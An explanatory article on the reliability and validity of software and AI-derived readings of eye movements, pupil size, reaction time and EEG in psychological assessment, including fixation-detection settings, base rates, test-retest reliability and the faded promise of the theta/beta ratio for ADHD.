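# How reliable are AI readings of gaze, reaction time and other bodily signals in psychological assessment?

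## What is recorded from the body, and how does software turn it into a score?

Psychological assessment means finding out how a person thinks, feels, learns or behaves, usually to make a diagnosis, plan a treatment or arrange help at school. Its ordinary tools are interviews, questionnaires, observation and standardised tests. Newer tools record bodily signals, such as eye movements, pupil size, brain waves, sweating and heartbeat, while a person looks at a screen or does a task. Software converts the recording into a number, a label such as "likely ADHD" (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), or a written interpretation. Any such output is a *reading*. Products already on sale include QbTest, a reaction-time test for ADHD, and gaze tests for autism.

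People can distort their answers on a questionnaire, and two clinicians can watch the same child and disagree. Bodily signals are attractive because they seem harder to distort; few people, for example, can control the size of their pupils. But a raw recording is a long list of numbers, and turning it into a statement about a person involves many choices, including what to delete, where to set a threshold and whom to compare the person with. The psychologist or teacher who receives the reading seldom sees those choices.

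### What the instruments record

Most eye trackers are video cameras with an infrared lamp. The lamp makes a small reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and when the eye turns, the centre of the pupil moves relative to that reflection. The software uses the distance between the two to estimate the gaze point, the place where the person is looking. The pupil points in a slightly different direction from the person's gaze, by an amount that varies from person to person, so each session begins with calibration. The person looks at targets in known positions, typically between 1 and 13 of them according to *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025), and the software adjusts its estimates to fit. Most commercial screen-based trackers then come within about half a degree of the true gaze point, or 5 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away,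 at least with healthy and cooperative adults. Some trackers skip calibration, and the same article cites one that was off by 4 degrees on average across 367 people. That is about 4 centimetres at the same distance, which is accurate enough to tell whether a person is looking at the left or right half of a screen, but not which word a child is reading.

Eyes move in jumps called *saccades*, with pauses between them called *fixations*. Langner, Toreini and Maedche (2025), in *Eye-Based Recognition of User Traits and States*, a review of 90 studies, report that fixations last 50 to 300 milliseconds or more and saccades 10 to 100. How much of this movement an eye tracker captures depends on its sampling rate, which ranges from 30 to about 2,000 measurements per second. At 30 per second, the measurements are 33 milliseconds apart. That is enough to establish which object a person looked at, but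 a short saccade can fall entirely between two measurements. Measuring a saccade's peak speed requires 200 to 300 per second.

The same camera measures pupil size, which interests psychologists because pupils widen with mental effort and arousal. Pupils also widen in the dark. With many trackers, a change in pupil size produces an apparent shift in gaze, sometimes of several degrees, even when the eye has not turned.

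Reaction time is a behaviour, since the person presses a key on purpose, but it belongs with the other signals because software records it to the millisecond and interprets it in the same way. The usual measure is the continuous performance test, a deliberately dull computer task. *Dynamic Changes in the Quantitative Electroencephalographic Spectrum During Attention Tasks* describes one version, the third edition of the Conners test, in which letters appear on a screen for 14 minutes over 360 trials and the person presses a key for every letter except X. The software counts omissions (missed targets) and commissions (presses on X), and calculates the average speed of correct responses and how much that speed varied. It also counts presses made less than 100 milliseconds after a letter appears, which is too soon to be a response to that letter.

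The remaining signals come mostly from sensors on the skin. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures tiny voltages at the scalp, and software separates them into slow and fast waves. One well-known reading for ADHD, the theta/beta ratio, divides the power of the slow theta waves by that of the faster beta waves. Skin conductance rises when sweat glands become active, which is a rough sign of arousal. Heart rate comes from chest electrodes or from a sensor that shines light into the skin and tracks the pulse of blood. Small differences in conditions can affect electrode recordings, and *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* lists hand washing, the type of gel, and the room's temperature and humidity among the details that laboratories should report. Of the 90 eye-tracking studies that Langner and colleagues reviewed, 43 also recorded other signals, most often skin conductance (17), EEG (16)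 or a heart signal (15).

### From raw samples to features

The raw file from a gaze recording is a table with a time and two screen coordinates in each row. At 250 samples a second, a ten-minute session produces 150,000 rows.

Software cleans the recording before scoring it. Some rows are empty because the person blinked or looked away, and Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, estimate that blinks alone can remove up to about 10% of the data. Dunn, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)*, quote a typical cleaning procedure as an example of good reporting. It discards points far beyond the screen edge, fills gaps of up to 25 milliseconds with a smooth curve, and deletes 75 milliseconds of data on either side of any gap that remains. Pupil recordings need similar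 treatment. For *Eyes on the Pupil Size*, a study of people with the language disorder aphasia, the researchers cut 100 milliseconds around every blink, filled the gap with a straight line, smoothed the result, and then compared each trial with a baseline.

Next the software has to find the fixations. The commonest method uses speed, and Guo, Abdrabou and Kasneci (2026), in *Lazy or Efficient?*, set it out in full. The program converts screen positions into degrees of visual angle, *X* and *Y*, smooths them lightly, and calculates the speed of the eye between each sample and the one before:

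speed = √[(change in *X*)² + (change in *Y*)²] ÷ (time between samples)

The software labels each gaze sample as a saccade if the eye is moving at 30 degrees per second or faster, and as a fixation if it is moving more slowly. It then joins neighbouring samples that have the same label and relabels any fixation shorter than 60 milliseconds as a saccade.

Both numbers are defaults that users can change, and they affect the results. At 250 samples a second, the threshold of 30 degrees per second amounts to a shift of 0.12 degrees between samples. Nyström and colleagues report that the sample-to-sample jitter of remote trackers ranges from 0.03 to 1.03 degrees. On a tracker with high jitter, the recorded speed of a still eye can therefore cross the threshold repeatedly unless smoothing removes enough of the jitter.

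The number of fixations recorded depends on the program as well as the person. The developers of *GraFIX*, a tool for coding such data, ran several methods on the same recordings. Even in the cleaner set, a speed filter found 1,199 fixations where human coders found 973, and the average fixation lasted 554 milliseconds instead of 675. *Noise-robust fixation detection in eye movement data* states that "a fixation is defined by how it is computed." Anyone comparing two results would want to know the method and its thresholds, but researchers often leave them out. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 review, found that only nine of 23 studies clearly named their detection method, and 14 omitted the numerical thresholds.

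Noise in a recording can also look like a psychological difference. Niehorster and colleagues give the example of a study in which fixations get shorter as children get older. Recordings from young children contain more jitter and more gaps, which alone can change the fixation lengths the software reports, so the trend may not reflect a change in how children look at things. The same concern applies to any group that fidgets more than its comparison group, such as children with ADHD.

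The software then reduces the events to *features*, single numbers that summarise the session. These include the number of fixations, their average length, the length of the saccades, the blink rate, and the share of time spent looking at an area of interest, for example the eyes in a photograph of a face. The list grows quickly when it includes the minimum, maximum and spread of each. *Application of Eye Movement Analysis in Medicine* (Nurhasan and Kasprowski, 2026) describes a study that used 224 features from children watching videos.

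### Three ways to interpret the features

**Comparison with a normal sample** is the easiest to follow. The publisher of a test gives it to a large group of ordinary people and works out the average and the spread (the standard deviation) for each age. A raw score then becomes a T-score:

T = 50 + 10 × (raw score − average for that age) ÷ (standard deviation for that age)

On the T-score scale, 50 is average and every ten points is one standard deviation. For example, if nine-year-olds missed six targets on average with a standard deviation of four, a nine-year-old who missed twelve would have a T-score of 65, a common cut-off. *The Association Between Hippocampal Volume and Level of Attention* used a Korean attention test in which a T-score above 65 means "some probability of ADHD."

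The cautious wording is right because, if scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of ordinary children score above 65 on any one measure. The Korean test has four measures (omissions, commissions, average speed and variability). If these were independent, about 24% of ordinary children would score above 65 on at least one. They are not independent, so the true share is smaller, but still more than 7%.

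The comparison group matters as much as the cut-off. *Interaction effects of GIT1 and DRD4 gene variants* reports that the norms for another Korean test come from 847 children aged 5 to 15, which is fewer than 80 on average for each year of age. Scores also vary with sex and the mother's education. *Sociodemographic correlates of cognitive performance in healthy children and adolescents* reports that, among 887 healthy young people, ten-year-old boys made about two more false responses than girls of the same age, though this gap had reversed by the late teens. Children of highly educated mothers made about one fewer than other children. A table that corrects only for age will therefore make some children look worse partly because of their sex or their mother's education.

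**A classifier trained on diagnosed people** works differently. Researchers record one group with a diagnosis and another without, and give the software both the features and the diagnoses. The software searches for the combination of features that best separates the groups. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the outcome of this training is a weight for each feature, and the formula for a new person is

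*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

where the *x*'s are the person's features, the *b*'s are the weights (*b*₀ is a constant), and *p* is a probability between 0 and 1. A cut-off, often 0.5, turns the probability into a label. More elaborate classifiers replace the weighted sum with something harder to inspect, but they train on labelled examples in the same way.

Nurhasan and Kasprowski describe a study in which children aged 6 to 10 took a continuous performance test while a tracker followed their eyes. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to tell children with ADHD from the others. Using test scores alone, the model identified 53% of the children with ADHD. Adding features such as the share of time spent looking at the centre of the screen raised this to 83%, but the share of children without ADHD whom it classified correctly fell from 93% to 86%.

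A classifier only determines whether a recording looks more like those of the diagnosed group or those of the other group. It still assigns a child who is anxious or short of sleep to one of the two, even if the training data included no such children. The training groups also tend to be small. The studies that Langner and colleagues reviewed had 46 participants on average, though they dealt mostly with emotions and mental workload and did not cover diseases.

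The newest method uses **a general-purpose language model** to write an interpretation. Most earlier software for body signals produces output in a fixed format, either a label or a risk score (Han, Beyan and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models in medical time series analysis*). A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT can take in the signal together with the person's age, history and the clinician's question, and return paragraphs. To give the model the signal, developers cut it into short patches that the model processes like words, draw it as an image, or describe it in text.

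*From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) prints the instructions given to the model in a reading assistant. The model receives the paragraph a person has just read and a list of the words the person looked at, with times. It must then report long fixations, returns to earlier sentences, skipped passages and moments of "staring away after a concept", and list any struggles that might call for help. The instructions do not include how long an ordinary reader looks at a hard word, a comparison table or data from a diagnosed group. The model has only its general training to go on, but its report can still sound as confident as a clinical one.

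Han and colleagues count hallucination, confident statements that the data do not support, among the unsolved problems. In *BrainBench*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 13 models analyse real EEG recordings and write reports, and the best overall score was about 76 out of 100. They switched off the models' optional reasoning modes, so the score probably understates what such systems can do. It also measures whether a model computed and described the signal correctly, not whether the person has the condition. The program that Guo and colleagues tested instead has a language model write code for the speed method above. That code then does the measuring, and anyone can inspect it.

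### What the accuracy figures mean

*Reliability* is how consistently a person gets the same score when repeating the test. Researchers usually express it as an intraclass correlation, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). *Validity* is how well the score reflects what its makers intend it to measure. A tracker could produce the same average fixation length for a child every week even if fixation length had little to do with the child's attention.

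Researchers check a diagnostic reading by comparing it with a *reference standard*, the best diagnosis available. Autism and ADHD have no diagnostic blood test, so the reference standard is usually an expert's clinical assessment. A classifier trained on these diagnoses can reproduce the experts' mistakes.

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test marks positive. *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test marks negative. A lower cut-off catches more affected people but raises more false alarms, so each figure means little without the other. The *AUC* (area under the curve) summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen affected person scores as more likely affected than a randomly chosen unaffected one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The combined ADHD classifier had an AUC of 0.89,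 so it would rank about 89 such pairs in 100 correctly. AUC is useful for comparing methods, but clinicians don't assess people in such pairs.

The *likelihood ratio* shows how far a result should shift an opinion about whether someone has a condition. For a positive result, it is sensitivity divided by the share of unaffected people who test positive. For the combined ADHD classifier, that is 0.833 ÷ 0.138, or about 6, so a positive result is about six times as common among children with ADHD as among those without.

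A psychologist with a positive result wants to know the chance that it is right, which none of these figures gives. This chance is called the *positive predictive value*, and it depends on the *base rate*, how common the condition is among the people taking the test. Suppose 1,000 people take a test that is 80% sensitive and 80% specific.

| | Half have the condition | 5% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
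| People with the condition | 500 | 50 |
| Correct positives | 400 | 40 |
| People without the condition | 500 | 950 |
| False positives | 100 | 190 |
| All positives | 500 | 230 |
| Share of positives that are right | 80% | 17% |

The test is the same in each column, but the 5% group contains so many unaffected people that a fifth of them outnumber the affected ones nearly four to one. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer faster. It is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. At a base rate of 5%, the odds before the test are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4 in 23, or 17%.

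The left-hand column resembles many research studies, which recruit similar numbers of affected and unaffected people, and perhaps some specialist clinics. The right-hand column is closer to screening a whole school. Even the combined ADHD classifier would be right in only about 24% of its positives where 5% of children have the condition. In the right-hand column, 760 of the 770 negative results are correct, but clearing every child without testing would already be right 95% of the time. For 80% of positives to be correct in the school, as in the clinic, the 80% sensitive test could raise no more than 10 false alarms among the 950 unaffected children, which requires a specificity of almost 99%.

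## Would the same person get the same reading tomorrow?

Sensitivity and specificity usually come from studies that test each person once. But a child may score above the cut-off on Monday and below it on Tuesday, even though ADHD does not come or go overnight. How often this happens depends on the score's *test-retest reliability*.

### From reliability to a margin of error

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, write the intraclass correlation (ICC) as a share of variance:

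ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Variance between sessions comes from changes that affect the whole group, such as everyone improving with practice, while error variance comes from changes that move some people up and others down. An ordinary correlation is unaffected by a shift that everyone shares, so if every child gained five points at the second sitting, the correlation could still be perfect, but this version of the ICC would fall.

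The ICC rises with the variance between people, so the same test has a higher ICC in a mixed group than in a uniform one. Dalbro, Elsais and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability, reliability, and stability of eye movement measurements*, recorded how accurately people's eyes jumped to a target. The ICC was 0.75 among 32 patients with Parkinson's disease or ataxia (a disorder of coordination), but only 0.28 among 25 healthy adults on the same machine. Nearly all the healthy adults landed close to the target, which left few real differences to detect. An ICC that a publisher calculates from a mixture of patients and volunteers may therefore overstate how reliable the test will be in a clinic that uses it only on referred children.

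An ICC is hard to apply to one person. The *standard error of measurement* turns it into points on the scale:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Here SD is the standard deviation of the scores, which is 15 on many psychological tests. With a reliability of 0.70, the error is 15 × √0.30, or about 8 points. The 95% band is about twice that, or ±16, so a score of 100 is compatible with anything from 84 to 116. With a reliability of 0.90, the band narrows to about ±9.

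Comparing scores from two sittings is harder still, because both contain error. The error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, so at a reliability of 0.70 a score has to change by about 23 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At 0.90 it has to change by about 13. Clinicians who repeat a test to see whether a medicine is working need these thresholds, which are larger than the margin of error for a single score.

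A child's label can change even when their score moves only a little. About 7% of ordinary children exceed a T-score cut-off of 65. If scores follow a bell curve and the reliability is 0.70, only about four in ten of those children would exceed it again at a second sitting. At a reliability of 0.90, about two in three would.

### Why differences are noisier than their parts

Many readings are one measurement minus another. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and the score is how much longer they take when the word names a different colour ("red" printed in blue). A pupil response is the size of the pupil after an event minus its size before.

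If the two scores have the same variance and the same reliability *r*, and correlate with each other at *c*, then

reliability of the difference = (*r* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

Suppose two scores each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, so 0.8 of the variance is real and 0.2 is error. If the scores correlate at 0.7, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, such as a person's general quickness, and leaves 0.2 of real variance. The errors are unrelated, so their variances add up to 0.4. The difference therefore has a reliability of 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 0.33, although both scores were fairly reliable.

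Hedge and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. In the flanker task, people report the direction of an arrow while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. In one group of students, reaction times had ICCs of 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they conflicted. The difference between each student's reaction times in the two conditions had an ICC of 0.40.

### The reliability paradox

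Hedge and colleagues chose the flanker task and six others because psychologists regard them as dependable. They recruited 154 students in three groups. The students did their tasks twice, three weeks apart and at the same time of day, with 600 to 720 trials per task. Where the table has two figures for a task, two groups did it.

| Task | Score | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Go/no-go | Presses on letters that call for no press | 0.76, 0.76 |
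| Posner cueing | Time saved when an arrow points to the right place | 0.70 |
| Stroop | Slowing when word and ink conflict | 0.60, 0.66 |
| Flanker | Slowing when surrounding arrows conflict | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Stop-signal | Time needed to cancel a press | 0.36, 0.49 |
| SNARC | Time saved when small numbers go with the left hand | 0.22 |
| Navon | Time saved in naming a large letter rather than the small ones that form it | 0 |

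The group effects were robust. In the Navon task, for example, students responded faster to the large letter by a similar amount in each session, but knowing who showed the biggest advantage in the first session did not help predict who would show it in the second. This is the *reliability paradox*. Experimenters prefer tasks in which nearly everyone shows the same effect, because a uniform effect is easy to detect in a small sample, but that uniformity leaves little difference between people to rank them by. The flanker score had a standard error of only 15 milliseconds, but the students' scores were too close together for even that precision to separate them reliably.

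The students also filled in a questionnaire about impulsiveness. Its scales had ICCs from 0.70 to 0.91, so it was possible to rank these students consistently, at least by questionnaire.

The go/no-go task is the closest of the seven to a continuous performance test. Its ICC of 0.76 was among the best, but its standard error was 5 to 6 percentage points, giving a 95% band of roughly ±11 to ±13 points. A student who pressed wrongly on 30% of the no-go letters could have a long-run rate anywhere from about 18% to 42%.

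Hedge and colleagues allowed that such tasks might still detect differences between groups, such as patients and healthy people. Other researchers went further and wrote that reliability hardly matters for group comparisons. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, argue that this confuses two kinds of effect. Slowing everyone down by the same amount is an effect within a group, and uniformity helps to reveal it. A gap between patients and healthy people is a difference between persons, and noise in the scores blurs it in the same way as it blurs any ranking. They derive a simple rule:

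observed gap = true gap × √ICC

where the gap is in standard deviations. With an ICC of 0.5, a true gap of one standard deviation shrinks to about 0.7, and a study needs twice as many people to find it. Assuming bell curves of equal width, the AUC would fall from 0.76 to 0.69. An unreliable score therefore limits how accurate a diagnostic reading can be, even if the two groups really differ.

The most obvious way to improve reliability is to add trials. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* tested more than 250 people over several days and found that reliability rose with the number of trials, at different rates for different tasks. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard estimate in test theory, raising reliability from 0.70 to 0.90 takes almost four times as many trials, so a 14-minute attention test would have to last nearly an hour. Extra trials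 in one sitting also don't correct for a bad night's sleep, and the same study concluded that stable scores may require more than one session.

Redesigning the task may work better. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions of the standard tasks that required people to process the conflicting information. Across five experiments, a flanker task and a combination of two other conflict tasks gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials each.

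A third possibility is to use a hierarchical statistical model, which analyses every trial from every person together, estimates how much of the variation is trial-to-trial noise, and pulls each person's score towards the group average, more strongly when that person's trials are few or erratic. Hedge and colleagues mention such models but caution that several of the remedies they suggest had not been tested on tasks like these. Although a model can separate noise from real differences between people, its scores will not rank people well if the task produces hardly any real differences.

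### How repeatable are current measures?

Pupil size is among the most repeatable signals. Dalbro and colleagues recorded volunteers twice, about an hour apart, and found ICCs of 0.94 for patients and 0.96 for healthy adults, partly because some people have larger pupils than others. Psychologists are usually more interested in how the pupil responds, which is measured as a difference score. *Investigating the test–retest reliability and behavioral correlates of pupil responses* reports two experiments with a memory task. Resting pupil size had ICCs of 0.81 and 0.92, while the response to a correctly spotted target had ICCs of 0.56 and 0.79. In *Reliability of task-based fMRI in the dorsal horn*, volunteers felt painful heat on two different days. Their skin conductance and heart responses had ICCs of 0.77, but their pupil responses had an ICC of only 0.34.

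Results for gaze vary even more. In the Dalbro study, patients' average fixation length had an ICC of 0.63 when the recordings were an hour apart and 0.56 over six recordings on two days. The average was about 1.3 seconds, and the researchers' 95% limits imply that two recordings of one patient could differ by about 2 seconds in either direction. They advise repeating the measurement before using it on an individual. *Smooth pursuit*, following a moving dot, had ICCs of only 0.07 to 0.32. Healthy adults followed the slowest dot almost perfectly both times (98.3% and 98.7%), so their scores barely differed from one another. The low ICC is misleading here, because a patient who dropped to 70% would still stand out.

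*The Effects of Mindfulness Meditation on Mechanisms of Attentional Control* includes a comparison group who repeated two visual search tasks after a month of listening to audiobooks. Correlations between the two sessions ranged from 0.36, for the time taken to start a saccade in one task, to 0.90, for fixation time in the other. High reliability for one eye-tracking measure is therefore little evidence that another is reliable.

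Some high reliability figures come from a single sitting, so they cannot show whether readings change from day to day. *Openness to experience predicts eye movement behavior during scene viewing* reports that fixation length and other gaze measures had a consistency of 0.97 to 0.98 between the two halves of each person's session, among 121 people. In the stop-signal task, Hedge and colleagues found reliability of 0.82 to 0.89 when they compared odd and even trials, but 0.36 to 0.49 when they compared sessions three weeks apart.

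Two recent AI-scored tests have better results. One is Pulse Focus, a phone game based on the Stroop task that gives players a Focus Performance Score from 0 to 100. In *Pulse Focus*, Debele, Goytom and Misbah (2026), who work for the company that makes the game, report ICCs of 0.83 to 0.93 across three sessions. These figures come from the archived keyboard data of 466 adults in an earlier experiment, none of whom played the game in that experiment. The game includes trials in which the player must hold back a response, but the earlier experiment had none, so the researchers gave everyone full marks for that part.

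The ICCs are also surprisingly high for about 240 trials per person across all sessions. By comparison, Hedge and colleagues got 0.60 to 0.66 from 720 Stroop trials in each session. One possible reason is that the Focus Performance Score includes overall speed and accuracy, which are more repeatable than the slowing alone. An independent team should repeat the analysis with people actually playing the game.

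Even if the figures hold, a person's label could easily change on a retest. The app calls a score below 44 "Low", a score of 54 or more "High", and anything in between "Moderate". Half of the people in the sample scored "Moderate", which implies a standard deviation of about 7 if the scores follow a bell curve. At a reliability of 0.83, the 95% band around a score is then about ±6 points. That 12-point range is wider than the whole "Moderate" category.

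The other test measures sustained attention in older people, who press one of two buttons to show whether a 6 is on the screen. Lin, Bai and colleagues added a laptop camera and software that tracks eyelids, mouth, head and gaze, and used a machine-learning model to combine these signals with reaction times and accuracy (*Artificial Intelligence–Based Computerized Digit Vigilance Test in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, 2025). Among 66 people who came back after two weeks, the ICC was 0.78, against 0.71 for the plain test. The confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.67 to 0.93 and 0.44 to 0.87 in the most favourable of three comparisons), so the improvement may be due to chance. It is also small in practice, since the standard error falls only from about 14 points to about 13 on a score that averages 247. Because the researchers trained the model to predict the plain test's own score, adding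 the camera may do little more than smooth that score.

A person's result can change more between two competing tests than between two sittings of the same test a fortnight apart. *A comprehensive longitudinal analysis of changes during Attention Deficit Hyperactive Disorder* compares two commercial attention tests, QbCheck and the second edition of the Conners test, in the same 36 patients. Scores with the same name correlated at only 0.36 for commissions, 0.43 for omissions and 0.66 for the variability of reaction time.

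### Webcams and testing at home

A laboratory tracker that comes within 5 millimetres of the true gaze point adds little noise when the areas of interest are large. A webcam has no infrared lamp, so the software has to estimate gaze from a plain picture of the eyes. Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested their company's webcam tracker, Chiasm, on 505 people using their own computers. Just after calibration the average error was 2.4 centimetres, nearly five times the laboratory figure. It was 3.2 centimetres in the next check, which used still targets instead of pulsing ones, and 3.8 after a three-minute game that encouraged people to move their heads. For people wearing glasses, the error after the game was 5 centimetres. WebGazer, a free and widely used alternative, was less accurate in a separate group of 101 people, with an error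 of 4.5 centimetres at the start and 6.2 after the game.

Chiasm's makers have an interest in a favourable comparison with WebGazer, but less reason to report that their own tracker deteriorates within minutes. Their absolute figures also look plausible beside those in a review, *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), which puts typical webcam error at 3 to 4.5 degrees, or about 3 to 5 centimetres at 60 centimetres from the screen. According to the review, webcams are usable for large areas of interest and long fixations.

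How much an error matters depends on the picture. If a face on the screen is 15 centimetres tall, its eyes and mouth are roughly 5 centimetres apart, so a vertical error of 3 centimetres is enough for a look at the eyes to be recorded as a look at the mouth. Chiasm also placed looks at the edge of the screen too close to the centre, which makes a person who scans the edges seem more interested in the middle than they are.

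Testing people outside the laboratory seems to matter less than the choice of camera and software. *Webcams as Windows to the Mind?* compared infrared tracker and webcam recordings of people made in the same session. The infrared tracker was the most accurate, and human coders who judged gaze from the webcam video were nearly as accurate. The program WebGazer was slower to pick up eye movements and less accurate, so the video contained information that the program missed. Testing people over the web, with a researcher supervising, added little noise.

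The reliability of unsupervised testing is harder to judge. Debele and colleagues found an ICC of 0.93 between two laboratory sessions and 0.83 between an online session and the first laboratory session. They attribute the difference to equipment and surroundings. But the online session had an ICC of 0.92 with the second laboratory session, so home testing alone doesn't explain the lower figure.

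### When the software changes the score

When a clinic uses the same tracker, program and settings at each visit, their quirks stay the same and do limited harm to agreement between visits. Readings are more likely to disagree if something changes from one visit to the next.

In *Systematic classification differences across eye movement detection algorithms*, Nir and Deouell (2026) ran seven methods for finding fixations on identical recordings of people looking at pictures. The worst methods found 39% of the fixation starts marked by a human expert, to within 40 milliseconds, and the best found 98%. The two worst methods look for measurements lying close together, whereas most of the others look for changes in speed. On recordings from a different make of tracker, those two did better than the simple speed methods on most measures. A clinic that replaces its tracker therefore cannot assume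 that its old method is still the right one.

The choice of settings does not always change the result. *Introducing the kollaR package* shows one stretch of recording in which three speed thresholds gave consistent results, and another in which two methods disagreed about whether a fixation had occurred. But settings vary widely between studies. *A multiverse analysis of cleaning and analyzing procedures of eye movement data* cites a survey that found 11 combinations of settings among the publications that named their method. Laboratories also compute the theta/beta ratio in different ways.

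Some programs take their settings from the data. *VisiTrail* (2025), a tool for analysing gaze during an attention game, classes eye movements as saccades if they are faster than 721 pixels per second, because 75% of the speeds in its own sample were lower. A rule like that classes about a quarter of the measurements as saccades whatever the players did. In Nir and Deouell's recordings, human coders classed about 9% as saccades. If the developers recalculated the threshold after adding new players, the old players' scores would change too. In the program by Guo and colleagues, the language model can suggest new settings based on the data or the results. That may help with a difficult recording, but two visits by one child might then be analysed with different settings, and a user could choose whichever settings produce the expected answer.

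Missing data can vary with what the test is supposed to measure. Lin and colleagues leave out every video frame in which the software lost track of the face. If someone turns away or lets their head droop on a tired day, the average may leave out some of the evidence of tiredness.

Updates to the software or scoring formula can also change a reading. Dalbro and colleagues used two versions of the tracker's software within one study, and the manufacturer would not supply details of one of its filters. Debele and colleagues call the weights in their formula provisional and plan to recalculate them from touchscreen data. They have already raised the weight of the Stroop slowing from 0.15 to 0.32. With the initial weights, a player with 0.2 out of 1 for the slowing component and 0.8 for everything else gets a Focus Performance Score of 55, which is "High" by the current cut-offs. With the present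 weights, the same responses give 49, which is "Moderate".

To compare visits from before and after a software update, a clinician has to rescore the earlier recording with the new version, which is possible only if someone kept the recording. Lin and colleagues deleted their videos as soon as the face-tracking software had extracted the measurements. This protects participants' privacy, but the videos can't be rescored with a later version.

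## Does the signal show the condition or state it is said to show?

A reading can be stable across visits without measuring what it is said to measure. Snyder, Rugino and colleagues (2015), in *Integration of an EEG biomarker with a clinician's ADHD evaluation*, measured the theta/beta ratio of 198 children twice, about two and a half weeks apart on average, and found an ICC of 0.83, higher than for any of the seven laboratory tasks that Hedge and colleagues tested. The ratio reflects something fairly stable about a child, which could be ADHD, but could also be age or a tendency to get sleepy in a quiet room. Retesting cannot show which, because it measures reliability, and this is a question of construct validity.

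### Reasoning backwards from the signal

In most research on bodily signals, researchers put people into a known state, or recruit people with a known diagnosis, and record what their bodies do. Assessment instead infers the state from the recording. Neuroscientists call this *reverse inference*, and it is safe only if the signal seldom appears without the state.

Suppose people's pupils widen on 80% of hard problems and 10% of easy ones in a laboratory. The likelihood ratio is 8, so a widening pupil is good evidence of effort. In a classroom, the same people's pupils might still widen on 80% of hard problems, but also on 60% of easy ones because a cloud covers the sun or a door slams. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.3. If hard and easy problems are equally common, a widening pupil raises the chance of effort from 50% to only 57%, even though effort affects the pupil as it did before.

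*Auto Detecting Cognitive Events Using Machine Learning on Pupillary Data* (2024) lists stress and individual biology, along with light and effort, as influences on pupil size. Some of its 57 participants had pupils that narrowed sharply at the start of a trial, while others had pupils that hardly changed.

The same response also occurs in different conditions. *The Pupil‐Brain System at Rest*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which the pupils of adults with ADHD widened less than usual during an attention task. *Identifying an oculomotor phenotype for adolescent depression* reports that depressed teenagers' pupils widened less than those of healthy teenagers as they waited for a target. A classifier for ADHD could therefore label a depressed teenager as having ADHD.

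### The rise and decline of the theta/beta ratio

Theta waves have about 4 to 8 cycles a second and become stronger when people are drowsy. Beta waves have more than about 13 cycles a second, and researchers have linked weak beta to poor concentration. The theory behind the theta/beta ratio is that the brains of children with ADHD are under-aroused, with too much theta and too little beta.

Early studies reported very high accuracy for the theta/beta ratio, an EEG measure, in identifying ADHD. Strzelczyk, Vetsch and Langer (2026), in *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis*, trace much of the enthusiasm to a multi-centre study that reported 86% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Kanda, Anghinah and colleagues (2009), in *The clinical use of quantitative EEG in cognitive disorders*, quote pooled figures of 86–90% and 94–98%. If the scores of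 people with and without ADHD follow bell curves of equal width, 86% and 98% imply that the two averages are about 3.1 standard deviations apart, compared with about two for the heights of men and women.

Strzelczyk and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. In the early studies, the ADHD groups were about five times as large as the control groups. The studies also excluded children who had anxiety, depression or a learning disorder, although 60–80% of children with ADHD have another condition. They therefore compared clear cases with healthy children, who are easier to tell apart than the children a clinic sees. The studies also didn't report how much data they discarded from each group because of movement. Children with ADHD move more, and movement can change the ratio.

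In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised NEBA, a device that measures the ratio of theta to beta waves in the EEG, as an aid to clinicians assessing ADHD. That year Martijn Arns and colleagues published a meta-analysis that weakened the case for using the ratio. Heinrich, Busch and colleagues (2014) report in *EEG spectral analysis of attention in ADHD* that the meta-analysis pooled nine studies with about 1,200 children and adolescents with ADHD and 500 without. The average ratios of the two groups differed by 0.62 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Arns and colleagues argued that even this figure was misleading, because the gap had shrunk over the years as the ratio rose among children without ADHD. One possible reason for the rise is that children now sleep less. If so, the ratio is partly a measure of sleepiness.

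Another possibility was that laboratories had changed how they calculated the ratio. Van Dijk, deBeus and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Different Spectral Analysis Methods for the Theta/Beta Ratio Calculate Different Ratios* by applying five methods to the same recordings from 328 young people with ADHD and 151 without. The co-authors included Arns and Vincent Monastra, one of the ratio's early proponents.

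The ratio depended heavily on how the software calculated it. At an electrode on the crown of the head, the ADHD group's average was 9.8 when the software calculated a ratio for every two-second stretch and then averaged them. It was 8.4 when the software averaged the brain waves over the session first, and 1.1 when it also corrected for background activity. Who meets a fixed cut-off therefore depends on the method. One trial of EEG training had admitted only children with a ratio of at least 4.5. The average young person without ADHD scored 7.9 by the second method and would have qualified. After the correction, that average fell to 1.0 and hardly anyone would have qualified.

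However, the methods ranked the young people in nearly the same order, and none showed a statistically significant difference between the groups (Cohen's *d* ranged from 0.10 to 0.22). The choice of method therefore doesn't explain why the early findings faded.

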